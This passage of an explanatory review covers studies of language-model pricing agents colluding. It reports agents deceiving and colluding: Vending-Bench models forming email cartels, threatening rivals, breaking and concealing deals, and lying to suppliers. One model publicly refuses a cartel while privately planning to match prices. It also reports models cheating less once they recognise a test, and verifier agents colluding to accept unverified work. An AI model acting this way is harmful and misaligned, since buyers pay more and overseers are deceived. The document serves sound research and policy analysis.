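Tran and Yu compared what several models wrote with what they did. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15% of its replies when it reasoned before answering. But when the researchers forced its rival to cut its price, Qwen3-8B lowered its own by no more than a seller with no interest in punishment would. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of replies and responded strongly to price cuts. When it was told to ignore future profit, it mentioned them in only 2%. GPT-5.2's writing therefore changed along with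 its behaviour, but similar writing from Qwen3-8B was a poor predictor of what it would do. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) similarly found, across nine models, that high prices did not reliably indicate whether a model's reasoning was accurate.

The agents may also be repeating advice from their training data. Business writing contains a lot of advice against price wars, and some of GPT-4's plans resemble generic business advice. One plan included the instruction "Coordinate with the production team" to cut costs, although costs in the experiment are fixed and there is no production team. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others preferred undercutting. A model could learn that preference from text without analysing its own market. GPT-5.2's training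 data may even include descriptions of this experiment, since OpenAI released the model almost two years after the first version of the paper.

Fish and colleagues reply that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training documents. They add that if the concern is correct, their results are more worrying, because future models will train on even more writing about collusion, including court cases about pricing software, and so may become more inclined to collude.

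The reason a model keeps prices high matters for predicting when they will fall, even if it makes no difference to the harm to buyers. A model that only repeats advice should keep its prices high even when future profits don't count. GPT-5.2 cut its prices to the competitive level in that case, so it was doing more than repeating advice.

### How sellers responded to ordinary price changes

To find out whether the agents rewarded and punished each other, Fish and colleagues looked at how each price depended on the two prices before it. They fitted the equation

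next price = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

to periods 101 to 300, with a separate constant for each seller in each run. A positive b means that a seller tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. A positive a means that changes persist for a while. Garra fitted the same equation to DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Model and prompt | a (own last price) | b (rival's last price) |
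|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

With GPT-4, the prompt that led to higher prices also led to stronger and longer-lasting responses to the rival, which Fish and colleagues call consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the stronger response accompanied lower prices. Garra warns that these prices settled early, so the DeepSeek figures may mostly describe prices that were hardly moving.

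Even the GPT-4 response is far too small to deter a rival from cutting its price. With b = 0.103, GPT-4 lowers its price by about 1 cent in the period after a rival cuts its price by 10 cents. If the rival keeps its price down, the total response grows to 10 × 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or about 2 cents. A seller that cares only about this period's profit would lower its price by about 4 cents, because a lower price becomes more profitable when a rival charges less.

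Suppose a seller at the monopoly price of 1.93 permanently cuts its price to 1.66. If its rival responds as the equation predicts, the rival's price gradually falls to about 1.87. The cut then raises the seller's profit from 0.337 to about 0.39 per period.

A positive b can also appear when an agent has no reason to punish. Tran and Yu changed the goal in the profit prompt to this period's profit alone and ran it with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's b was 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

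GPT-4 might still have punished a large price cut. The equation describes only the price changes that occurred, and if a threat works perfectly, nobody makes the cut that would trigger it. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect such threats from prices alone, which is partly why they examined the agents' notes.

### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues dealt with the same problem by forcing one seller to undercut. Tran and Yu adapted the method to language models. They copy a running market, including the price history and both agents' notes, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%. Both markets then continue with the same random draws, as far as the software allows, so any difference in the rival's next price should come from the cut.

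| Model, with the profit prompt | Fall in rival's price per $1 of cut | Fall that would maximise current profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.01 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told to ignore future profit | $0.45 | $0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $0.23 | $0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.42 | $0.40 |

GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full. Even on the most cautious calculation, it lowered its price by more than $0.77 for each dollar of the cut. Current profit would explain everything the other agents did. GPT-5.2's response is also consistent with its notes, where one plan was to match a competitor's cut in the next round without going below it, and another was to keep a stable price of $1.81.

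Matching a price cut should deter it, because the seller that cuts loses far more than it gains. If a seller goes from 1.81 to 1.63 for one period, its profit rises from 0.328 to 0.368. If it then returns to 1.81 just as its rival comes down to 1.63, it earns only 0.230. If it stays at 1.63, both sellers earn 0.283, which is still less than the original 0.328. Tran and Yu repeated the forced cuts in the two runs with cartel-like prices, and the price-cutter lost money overall in both. They put little weight on these losses, however, because a cut lost about as much when the agents ignored the future and didn't punish. They base their conclusion that GPT-5.2 punishes cuts on the size of its response.

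Matching also helps explain why only two of the eight runs looked like a cartel. A seller that matches price cuts makes it unprofitable to undercut a high price, but matching doesn't get the sellers to a high price in the first place, and two pairs still ended up with low prices.

Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it is still unknown whether a threat of this kind supported the high prices in the original 42 runs. Fish and colleagues' main claim uses a broad definition of collusion that doesn't require such a threat. Under Harrington's stricter definition, the best evidence for collusion by language models told only to maximise long-run profit comes from two runs with GPT-5.2.

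## What strengthens or breaks collusion among language models

Most experiments with language-model sellers pair an agent with a copy of itself. Real competitors are likely to use different models, goals and data, and several 2026 studies test whether prices stay high despite such differences.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, covers the widest range of factors that strengthen or break collusion. The agents competed in the standard market and ran on a 32-billion-parameter (32B) version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompt told each agent its discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods.

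| Two sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner with a frozen table | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient 32B agent and patient 14B agent | 1.78 | 21% |

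The runs with Q-learners never met the 5% test, so their figures are the lower of the two prices in period 1,000 and slightly understate the average.

### One short-sighted seller

A trigger strategy works only if both sellers are patient, so one short-sighted seller should bring prices down to the competitive level. In the experiment, prices fell only about halfway to that level.

The remaining 10% doesn't require collusion. A seller that maximises current profit charges more when its rival does, so a patient rival can gain by keeping its own price high. The patient seller's most profitable steady price is 1.64. The other seller then does best by charging about 1.55, and the patient seller earns about 0.237 per period, compared with 0.223 when both charge 1.47. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the short-sighted agent settled at 1.60 and the patient one at 1.65, which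 is almost exactly the price that maximises its profit without any threat.

In a repeat of the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, prices were 2.31 with two patient agents, 2.00 when only one was patient, and 2.09 when one agent couldn't see its rival's prices. Both differences between sellers lowered prices, as in the earlier test, but all three prices were above the monopoly price of 1.93, so neither difference made prices competitive. GPT-5-mini was also poor at maximising profit. At 2.31 each seller earns only about 0.239, and two short-sighted agents charged 1.05, where each earns about a tenth of the competitive profit.

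### What the sellers can see

Punishment deters undercutting only if the rival notices the undercut. Keppo and colleagues add this to the patience calculation. Let D be a seller's profit in the period when it undercuts, C its profit from keeping to the high price, and N its competitive profit. If the rival detects an undercut with probability ρ, the seller must have a discount factor of at least

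δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the standard market, a firm earns 0.412 by undercutting the monopoly price, 0.337 by keeping to it and 0.223 under competition. With these profits, lowering the chance of detecting an undercut from 100% to 50% raises the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion from 0.40 to 0.57. But at the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a detection chance of about 3.5% would be enough to sustain it. An agent that can't see its rival's price can also infer an undercut from its own sales, since a rival's cut from 1.93 to 1.66 would reduce the agent's share of buyers from 36% to 22%. Poor detection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

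The run that Keppo and colleagues describe suggests a simpler explanation. The two agents never reached a high price that punishment could have sustained. The agent that was not shown its rival's prices chose 1.60 early and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55 to take more of the sales.

Bichler and colleagues examined the role of information more closely in their study of language-model sellers, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They compared two ways of deploying the same model:

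- In the single-price format, the agent sets one price every period. It sees the last 100 periods one by one, including its rival's prices.
- In the distribution format, the agent acts only every 25 or 50 periods. It sees a table summarising how each price has performed for it, without its rival's prices. It then assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and the software draws from these until the agent's next turn.

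The experiment tested both formats in a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Each unit costs 0.10 and buyers will pay up to 0.36. Theory predicts a price at or just above cost, no higher than 0.126 on this price grid. Two agents in the distribution format came close to that, and buyers kept about 95% of the available gains from trade, compared with 15% when two agents used the single-price format.

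The researchers started from the single-price format in the standard market and changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed at about the monopoly level when agents returned a probability distribution instead of a price, and a shorter history didn't lower them either. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the period-by-period history with a summary each roughly halved the price index. Making both changes lowered prices further, and the full distribution format brought the index down to 0.13. These effect sizes are rough because each version had only five runs, and results varied widely in the information tests.

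The agents' notes changed in the same way. When the agents saw the full history and their rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, whichever kind of output they gave. When they saw summaries and no rival prices, 3% to 6% of their notes did. Both studies find that two language-model sellers charge less when they know less about each other.

### Three, four and five sellers

With three, four and five patient agents, Keppo and colleagues report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. They measure all three percentages against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. As more sellers join the market, the competitive price falls, and the monopoly price rises slightly because buyers have more products to choose from. Solving the standard pricing equations for each number of sellers therefore gives larger percentages above the competitive level.

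| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rise above it | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowered prices, but by less than the published percentages suggest. Groups of three agents charged exactly the monopoly price. Groups of five never met the 5% test, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed to emerge. But even the lowest of the five prices ended, on average, about 15% above the competitive level.

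Other models can keep prices near the monopoly level with four sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran the standard market with four agents for 200 periods, using the cheapest model from each of four developers with reasoning set to the minimum. The agents received a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and saw the last 20 periods. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times.

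| Model running all four sellers | Average price | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |

In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that most buyers bought nothing. Buyers were worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less on average than under competition. GPT-5 nano's negative profit gain therefore doesn't mean that it competed hard.

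The choice of model matters a great deal when the number of sellers is fixed, which may explain why Lee's results with four sellers differ so much from those of Keppo's team. Different stopping rules may also contribute. Lee let every run continue to the end because a pilot suggested that stopping early would miss late price changes more often for some models than for others.

### Language models against standard learners

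Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices in their Q-learner tests to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the language model's stable prices as a signal to cooperate. The Q-learners may also have been poorly trained. With the exploration setting that the paper reports, a Q-learner tries only about 250 random prices during training, compared with about 250,000 in the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Even well-trained Q-learners coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners. The low prices in these tests are therefore weak evidence that mixing *types* of algorithm prevents collusion.

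Bichler and colleagues ran a tournament in their identical-products market to see how standard learners behave without language models. Seven learners played each other and copies of themselves, in 28 pairings with ten runs of ten million periods each. Prices ended at the competitive level in 25 pairings.

The clearest exception was UCB, the rule that Hansen, Misra and Pai studied. Two UCB sellers ended at about 0.34, close to the ceiling of 0.36, probably because their price experiments matched. Prices also stayed somewhat high when UCB faced PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises total reward over time. The remaining exception was PPO against a learner that predicts its rival's next price from recent ones. PPO's other five pairings ended at competitive prices, so maximising long-run reward is not enough to produce high prices.

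Many of these learners took a long time to become competitive, with a median of 600,000 periods for pairs that could learn only from the profits they actually earned. A language model can profit in the meantime. Over 2,000 periods, agents in the distribution format earned 71% to 72% of total profit against each of four standard learners, mainly by undercutting them. A firm could therefore have good reason to adopt a language model that pushes prices down.

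The advantage disappeared against learners that use the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned. One of them priced a step or two below a single-price agent's high price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The language model cut its price after about 200 periods.

### Setting a high price and being undercut

When two language models use different formats, one often holds a high price while the other charges slightly less. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

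In one run, a single-price agent faced an agent that saw summaries and returned probabilities every period. Each could see the other's prices. Over the last 100 periods, the single-price agent always charged the maximum price of 0.36. Its rival matched that price in two-thirds of those periods and priced one step lower in the rest, when it took every sale. The rival earned 66% of the profit.

The single-price agent had reason to tolerate the undercutting, because it still earned about 87 per period. At 0.126, the highest competitive price, each seller would earn 13. Retaliating would have made sense only if it got the rival to stop undercutting without starting a long price war.

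The researchers then hid the single-price agent's prices from its rival. The rival could no longer aim for one step below, but it learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices rose and fell in cycles, and the average dropped from 0.36 to 0.26, still far above the competitive level. Hiding prices is therefore less effective when another seller keeps setting a high price. Each of these mixed markets was run only once, so it is unclear how often these outcomes would occur.

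Keppo and colleagues saw a related pattern when they paired their 32B agent with a 14B one from the same family. In the run they describe, the larger model held its price fairly steady at about 1.82 and often wrote about avoiding price wars. The smaller model experimented more and gradually settled between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then cut its price to 1.75. If the smaller model charges 1.80, the larger one earns about 0.343 per period at that price and the smaller about 0.300, whereas each would earn 0.325 if both charged 1.79. The difference in size barely changed the average price, but the mixed pairs took 458 periods on average to settle, compared with 195 for two 32B agents.

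Keppo's larger model led prices upward and then earned more of the profit. Lee found the opposite among models from different developers. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices over about 30 periods and then barely changed them, and Gemini usually settled at the highest price. When Lee mixed two models in one market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. The two results are compatible because the seller with the slightly lower price earned more in both cases, and Keppo's larger model first led prices up and then became that seller.

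Lee's data also suggest that sellers rarely punished undercutting once prices had settled. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. If three sellers stay at the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. A cut that large might have drawn a stronger response, but these high prices look more like a failure to test undercutting than a reward-punishment scheme.

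### Mixing model families

Competing firms may find it easier to reach a shared high price if they use the same language model. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this possibility theoretically in *LLM Collusion*. They consider two sellers that rely on one model, whose tendency to recommend high prices changes as its developer retrains it.

Lee tested mixed markets, in which either two sellers used one model and two used another, or each seller used a different one of the four models. The average profit gain was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 when all four sellers used the same model, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

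Profit gains varied widely around the average, depending on which models were combined. Gemini and Claude together reached a gain of 0.92, higher than either reached alone. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 0.73, although the average of their separate results was 0.48. Claude and DeepSeek reached 0.33, below the 0.52 average of their separate results. The market with all four models had a gain of only 0.02. Lee's explanation is that Gemini keeps prices up by starting and stopping high, while Claude starts lower and follows its rivals down.

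That explanation fits the opening prices, but the evidence for individual combinations is weak. Lee compared seven mixed markets with their unmixed counterparts, and none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5 nano stops prices from settling. Prices settled in at least 14 of 20 runs in every combination without it, and in at most 5 of 20 in every combination with it.

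Lee's experiments don't test the retraining in Cao and Hu's theory, because the models stayed the same throughout. A developer that retrained a shared model on its customers' sales could still push all of them towards higher prices.

### Telling agents not to collude

A firm can tell a language model not to collude, which it can't do with a Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. The average price of two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so the agents had overcorrected, and few firms would accept the result.

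Other researchers found that prompt instructions had much weaker effects. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, report that DeepSeek-R1 agents in a similar market still tended towards tacit collusion when their prompts told them not to collude. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a market where agents chose quantities instead of prices, and found that a prohibition in the prompt also failed to reduce collusion there, but external enforcement did reduce it.

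The choice of model may explain much of the disagreement. Keppo's team used DeepSeek-R1 for its main experiments but tested the instruction only on GPT-5-mini, which also behaved in extreme ways when told to be patient or short-sighted. The wording of the instruction and the markets differed too. Running the same instruction on both models in the same market would separate the effect of the model from these other differences.

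Garra tried a warning instead of a prohibition in the DeepSeek-V3.1 markets. It began, "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator", and then mentioned possible penalties. With the profit prompt, the average price index fell from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

Garra then removed the warning and cut the agents' profits when prices stayed high. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge and with the chance that a regulator would detect it. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the reason for them. This lowered the index to 0.08, and prices ended above the competitive level in three of seven runs.

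Near the monopoly price, the penalty eventually takes about half of each seller's profit, leaving each with less than it would earn under competition. If both sellers stay at a more moderate price of 1.65, the penalty takes only about 7%, and each still earns more than at the competitive price. The agents charged 1.51 on average, so they cut prices further than the penalty required. They may have had trouble working out what was reducing their profits. With seven runs per condition, chance could also explain part of the difference between the penalty and the warning.

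Prices in Garra's experiment were lowest when a third seller picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Adding this seller lowered the competitive price for the two language models to about 1.39, and with the profit prompt they charged less than that, 1.33. Adding a seller doesn't reliably lower prices, since the three agents in Keppo's experiment reached the monopoly price. Garra's third seller started near the old competitive price and never followed the other two upward.

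## Agents that can talk to each other

In the experiments so far, sellers could see each other's prices but couldn't send messages. Agents that can write to each other can collude explicitly. They can agree on a specific high price in a one-sentence email, whereas some of the GPT-5.2 pairs, which couldn't communicate, never reached a high price. But agents can still break such an agreement.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

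Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, customers can demand refunds, and the machine costs $2 a day. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

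In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other and trade goods. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI models run businesses, lets the agents cooperate but scores each one only on its own balance. In the July 2026 round, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The agents could also report each other to the management.

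The published prompt instructs the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and states that only the final balance counts. Claude World, a fan site that summarises Andon Labs' findings, reports that the February 2026 round also used the instruction "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". None of these instructions mentions collusion, but the last one comes close to inviting it.

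In the arena, each agent negotiates its own costs, so unlike in the standard market, there is no single competitive or monopoly price to measure against. The main results are bank balances and quotations from the agents' emails and reasoning. These can establish that agents agreed on a price, but they provide little evidence of how much extra the customers paid.

### Cartels by email

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed the first widely reported cartel among AI pricing agents. It persuaded rivals to charge a common price, and bottled water rose to $3. Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the model: "My pricing coordination worked." Accounts differ on how many rivals took part. Claude World describes a cartel with all three, while TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one in the agreement on water.

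Opus 4.6 also raised the price of its Kit Kats by 75% when a rival ran short of them. That isn't collusion, because a seller can charge more during a competitor's shortage without anyone's cooperation.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. It also earned less, and lost in the arena to both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Andon Labs traced the lower earnings to ordinary business mistakes rather than to less collusion. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high from suppliers in general, and often left its machine mostly empty. It also priced cola well above its rivals and kept the price there when sales stopped, so some of its high prices were mistakes rather than collusion.

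In one run, Opus 4.8 accepted a proposal to coordinate, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened sellers who abandoned the agreed prices. In one email, it warned a rival that the rival would "bleed out first" in a price war, then offered to hold its own prices if the rival returned to the agreed prices.

That email describes a reward-punishment scheme in plain English. Researchers had to infer such a scheme from the price movements of Q-learning sellers, but here the agent stated the price it wanted, the punishment for undercutting, and a reason to believe the threat (deeper reserves). An agent can threaten a price war without being willing to fight one, so the prices after a rival ignored the warning would be better evidence of whether it would carry out the threat.

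Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes five arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both of them.

Andon Labs also ran its own business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time. Part of the gap may also be due to Fable 5 sending roughly six times as many emails to other agents. But Andon Labs found that the share of Fable 5's emails devoted to coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

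Fable 5 looked for other ways to control prices. In one instance, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In another, described in NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, it refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. If the matching kept prices high, the result would be closer to tacit collusion than to explicit collusion, and the emails would show only the refusal.

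### The one-cent undercut

The July round put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. It promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

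A one-cent price cut can greatly increase a seller's profit because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 people a day buy a drink. If the three sellers all charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns about $21.70 a day. If only GPT-5.6 Sol dropped its price to $2.14, it could sell to nearly all of them and earn about $64.

The rivals can retaliate by selling drinks at cost, and then nobody profits from them. Each day of this would cost GPT-5.6 Sol the $21.70 it could have earned by keeping its promise, so two days would slightly more than cancel its $42.30 gain. Since only the final balance counts, profit next week is worth as much as profit today. Undercutting therefore pays only if rivals are slow to notice or unwilling to retaliate for long. It also pays less if the machine runs out of stock, and GPT-5.6 Sol's sales pitch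 suggests that it might well have.

The simulated year also has a known last day. No one can punish an undercut made on that day, so each seller should undercut then. If everyone expects this, sellers gain nothing by keeping the agreement on the day before either, and the same reasoning works backwards to the start of the year. Perfectly rational sellers would hardly ever form a cartel under these conditions. The language models plainly don't always reason this way, since some of them kept their agreements for a while.

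The agents also broke many of their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attributes eleven broken agreements to Opus 5, two to GPT-5.6 Sol and one to Kimi K3. Opus 5 concealed one of its breaches for a week, according to TechFeed. It is hard to tell which model was the least reliable without knowing how many agreements each one made. The Vending Times article presents Opus 5's single-player score of $11,182 as its competition result, so the article's other figures deserve some caution.

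The broken agreements suggest that these agents were pursuing their own profit. Agents pursuing the group's combined profit would have kept the $2.15 floor, because together they earn more that way than in a price war. Some may also have been trying to outrank the others. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' description of the earlier Opus 4.6 as "highly motivated to win". A seller that wants to finish first gains from a rival's losses even when its own profit doesn't rise, which gives it a reason to break agreements that a real firm might not have.

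In other settings, collusion between language models has proved harder to break. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to verify each other's work, under a rule they couldn't satisfy and a reward that favoured accepting the work anyway. After being told that the reward had stopped, pairs still accepted unverified work in some episodes, including pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion. But when Cahyono replaced one agent while the reward was still in place, collusion formed again between the remaining agent and the new one, even if the new one was a different model.

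Q-learning sellers, by contrast, lost most of their coordination when they met a new partner. But a price cartel should be much less stable than the coordination in Cahyono's experiment, because an agent there had little to gain by betraying its partner, whereas a seller can triple its profit for a day by cutting its price by one cent.

### A round without cartels

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, covers a later round of four arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

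Opus 5.5 still lied to a new supplier in one single-player run. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Whatever stopped Opus 5.5 from fixing prices must therefore have been more specific than a general reluctance to deceive. Training against price-fixing in particular could have had this effect.

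Comparing the two rounds gives a rough idea of whether the cartels paid.

| Model | Round | Balance when playing alone | Balance in the arena | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |

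Every model earned less in the arena than in single-player, as expected when rivals share the location. Opus 5 lost the largest share of its single-player earnings, while Opus 5.5, which refused every cartel, lost the smallest. If cartels had protected profits well, the models in the July round should have lost less than those in September. However, the models faced different rivals in the two rounds, and Kimi K3, which finished July with about $3,200, has no single-player score in this comparison. The table therefore can't establish that collusion was unprofitable, but it contains no evidence that collusion was profitable.

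### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a simpler test. Three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, played a Bertrand game, the textbook market in which sellers compete by setting prices. They all paid the same wholesale price of 10.

In one version, the agents had a private channel and began colluding almost immediately. By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Such coordination is market allocation, in which rivals divide up products or customers to avoid competing for the same ones. Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.8 do this as well.

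In the other version, Anthropic removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but doesn't describe what the listings contained. If they contained only prices, the collusion would be tacit. If sellers could also write free text, they could have used the board to send messages, and the line between explicit and tacit collusion would be much less clear.

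Identical prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because competition between sellers of identical products also leads to a single price, at or just above cost. The evidence would be stronger if the shared price were well above cost, but Anthropic doesn't report what the agents charged, or what the competitive and monopoly prices were. It also doesn't report the number of runs or the models it used in this game.

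The missing details matter less for the version with a private channel, where the agents agreed on price floors in writing. But it isn't clear whether they kept to the floors or how much the floors raised prices. Anthropic also doesn't separate the results by number of sellers. An agreement among eight sellers would be especially interesting, since the price increase in Keppo and colleagues' experiment was smaller with five sellers than with three.

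Anthropic's explanation is that similar agents tend to do similar things. When it asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their copy of the code. Sellers this similar could end up at the same high price without responding to each other, much as the UCB sellers did when their price experiments matched. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, would help separate these explanations, because there is no particular reason to expect retaliation from sellers that are merely similar.

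Similarity can also destroy cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same basic temptation as Harrington's two-price example, and let them communicate. The agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### What the agents knew about the rules

The agents' reasoning makes these agreements hard to dismiss as accidents. Fable 5 described one plan as "technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and went ahead. In another run it first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Unlike a Q-learning seller, which has no concept of a cartel, Fable 5 recognized that it was proposing collusion and that collusion is illegal.

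How much this reveals about real businesses depends partly on how the agents interpreted the rules. Opus 4.8 considered whether it could be reported for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and carried on. That is a reasonable interpretation of a game that permits rivals to cooperate and scores only money, so the model would not necessarily collude when running a real business.

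This excuse is weaker for Fable 5, which had called price-fixing wrong even in a simulation. A real owner could also easily tell an agent that only profit matters, without thinking to add that cartels are illegal. But GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in its five runs against Fable 5, so the arena's incentives don't force a model to collude.

Opus 4.8 also sometimes declined, but apparently for a different reason. It called one proposal "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it do so. In a similar reading that it acknowledges is speculative, Andon Labs suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily others could detect the conduct rather than how much harm it does. If so,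 better monitoring would reduce collusion in the simulation, but it might also push agents from written agreements towards silent price-matching.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it may have behaved worse than it would with real ones. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player vending test and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

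*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a different test, in which models could cheat by taking a shortcut. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 formed no cartels in the arena, that could mean that it won't fix prices, or only that it won't do so when it thinks it is being tested.

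## Pricing software in real markets

According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, firms haven't used language models to set prices for long enough to produce public data at scale, although Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares. The best field evidence comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German fuel stations must report every price change to a government office within a minute, and websites and apps then publish it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017. They measured each station's margin, the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price.

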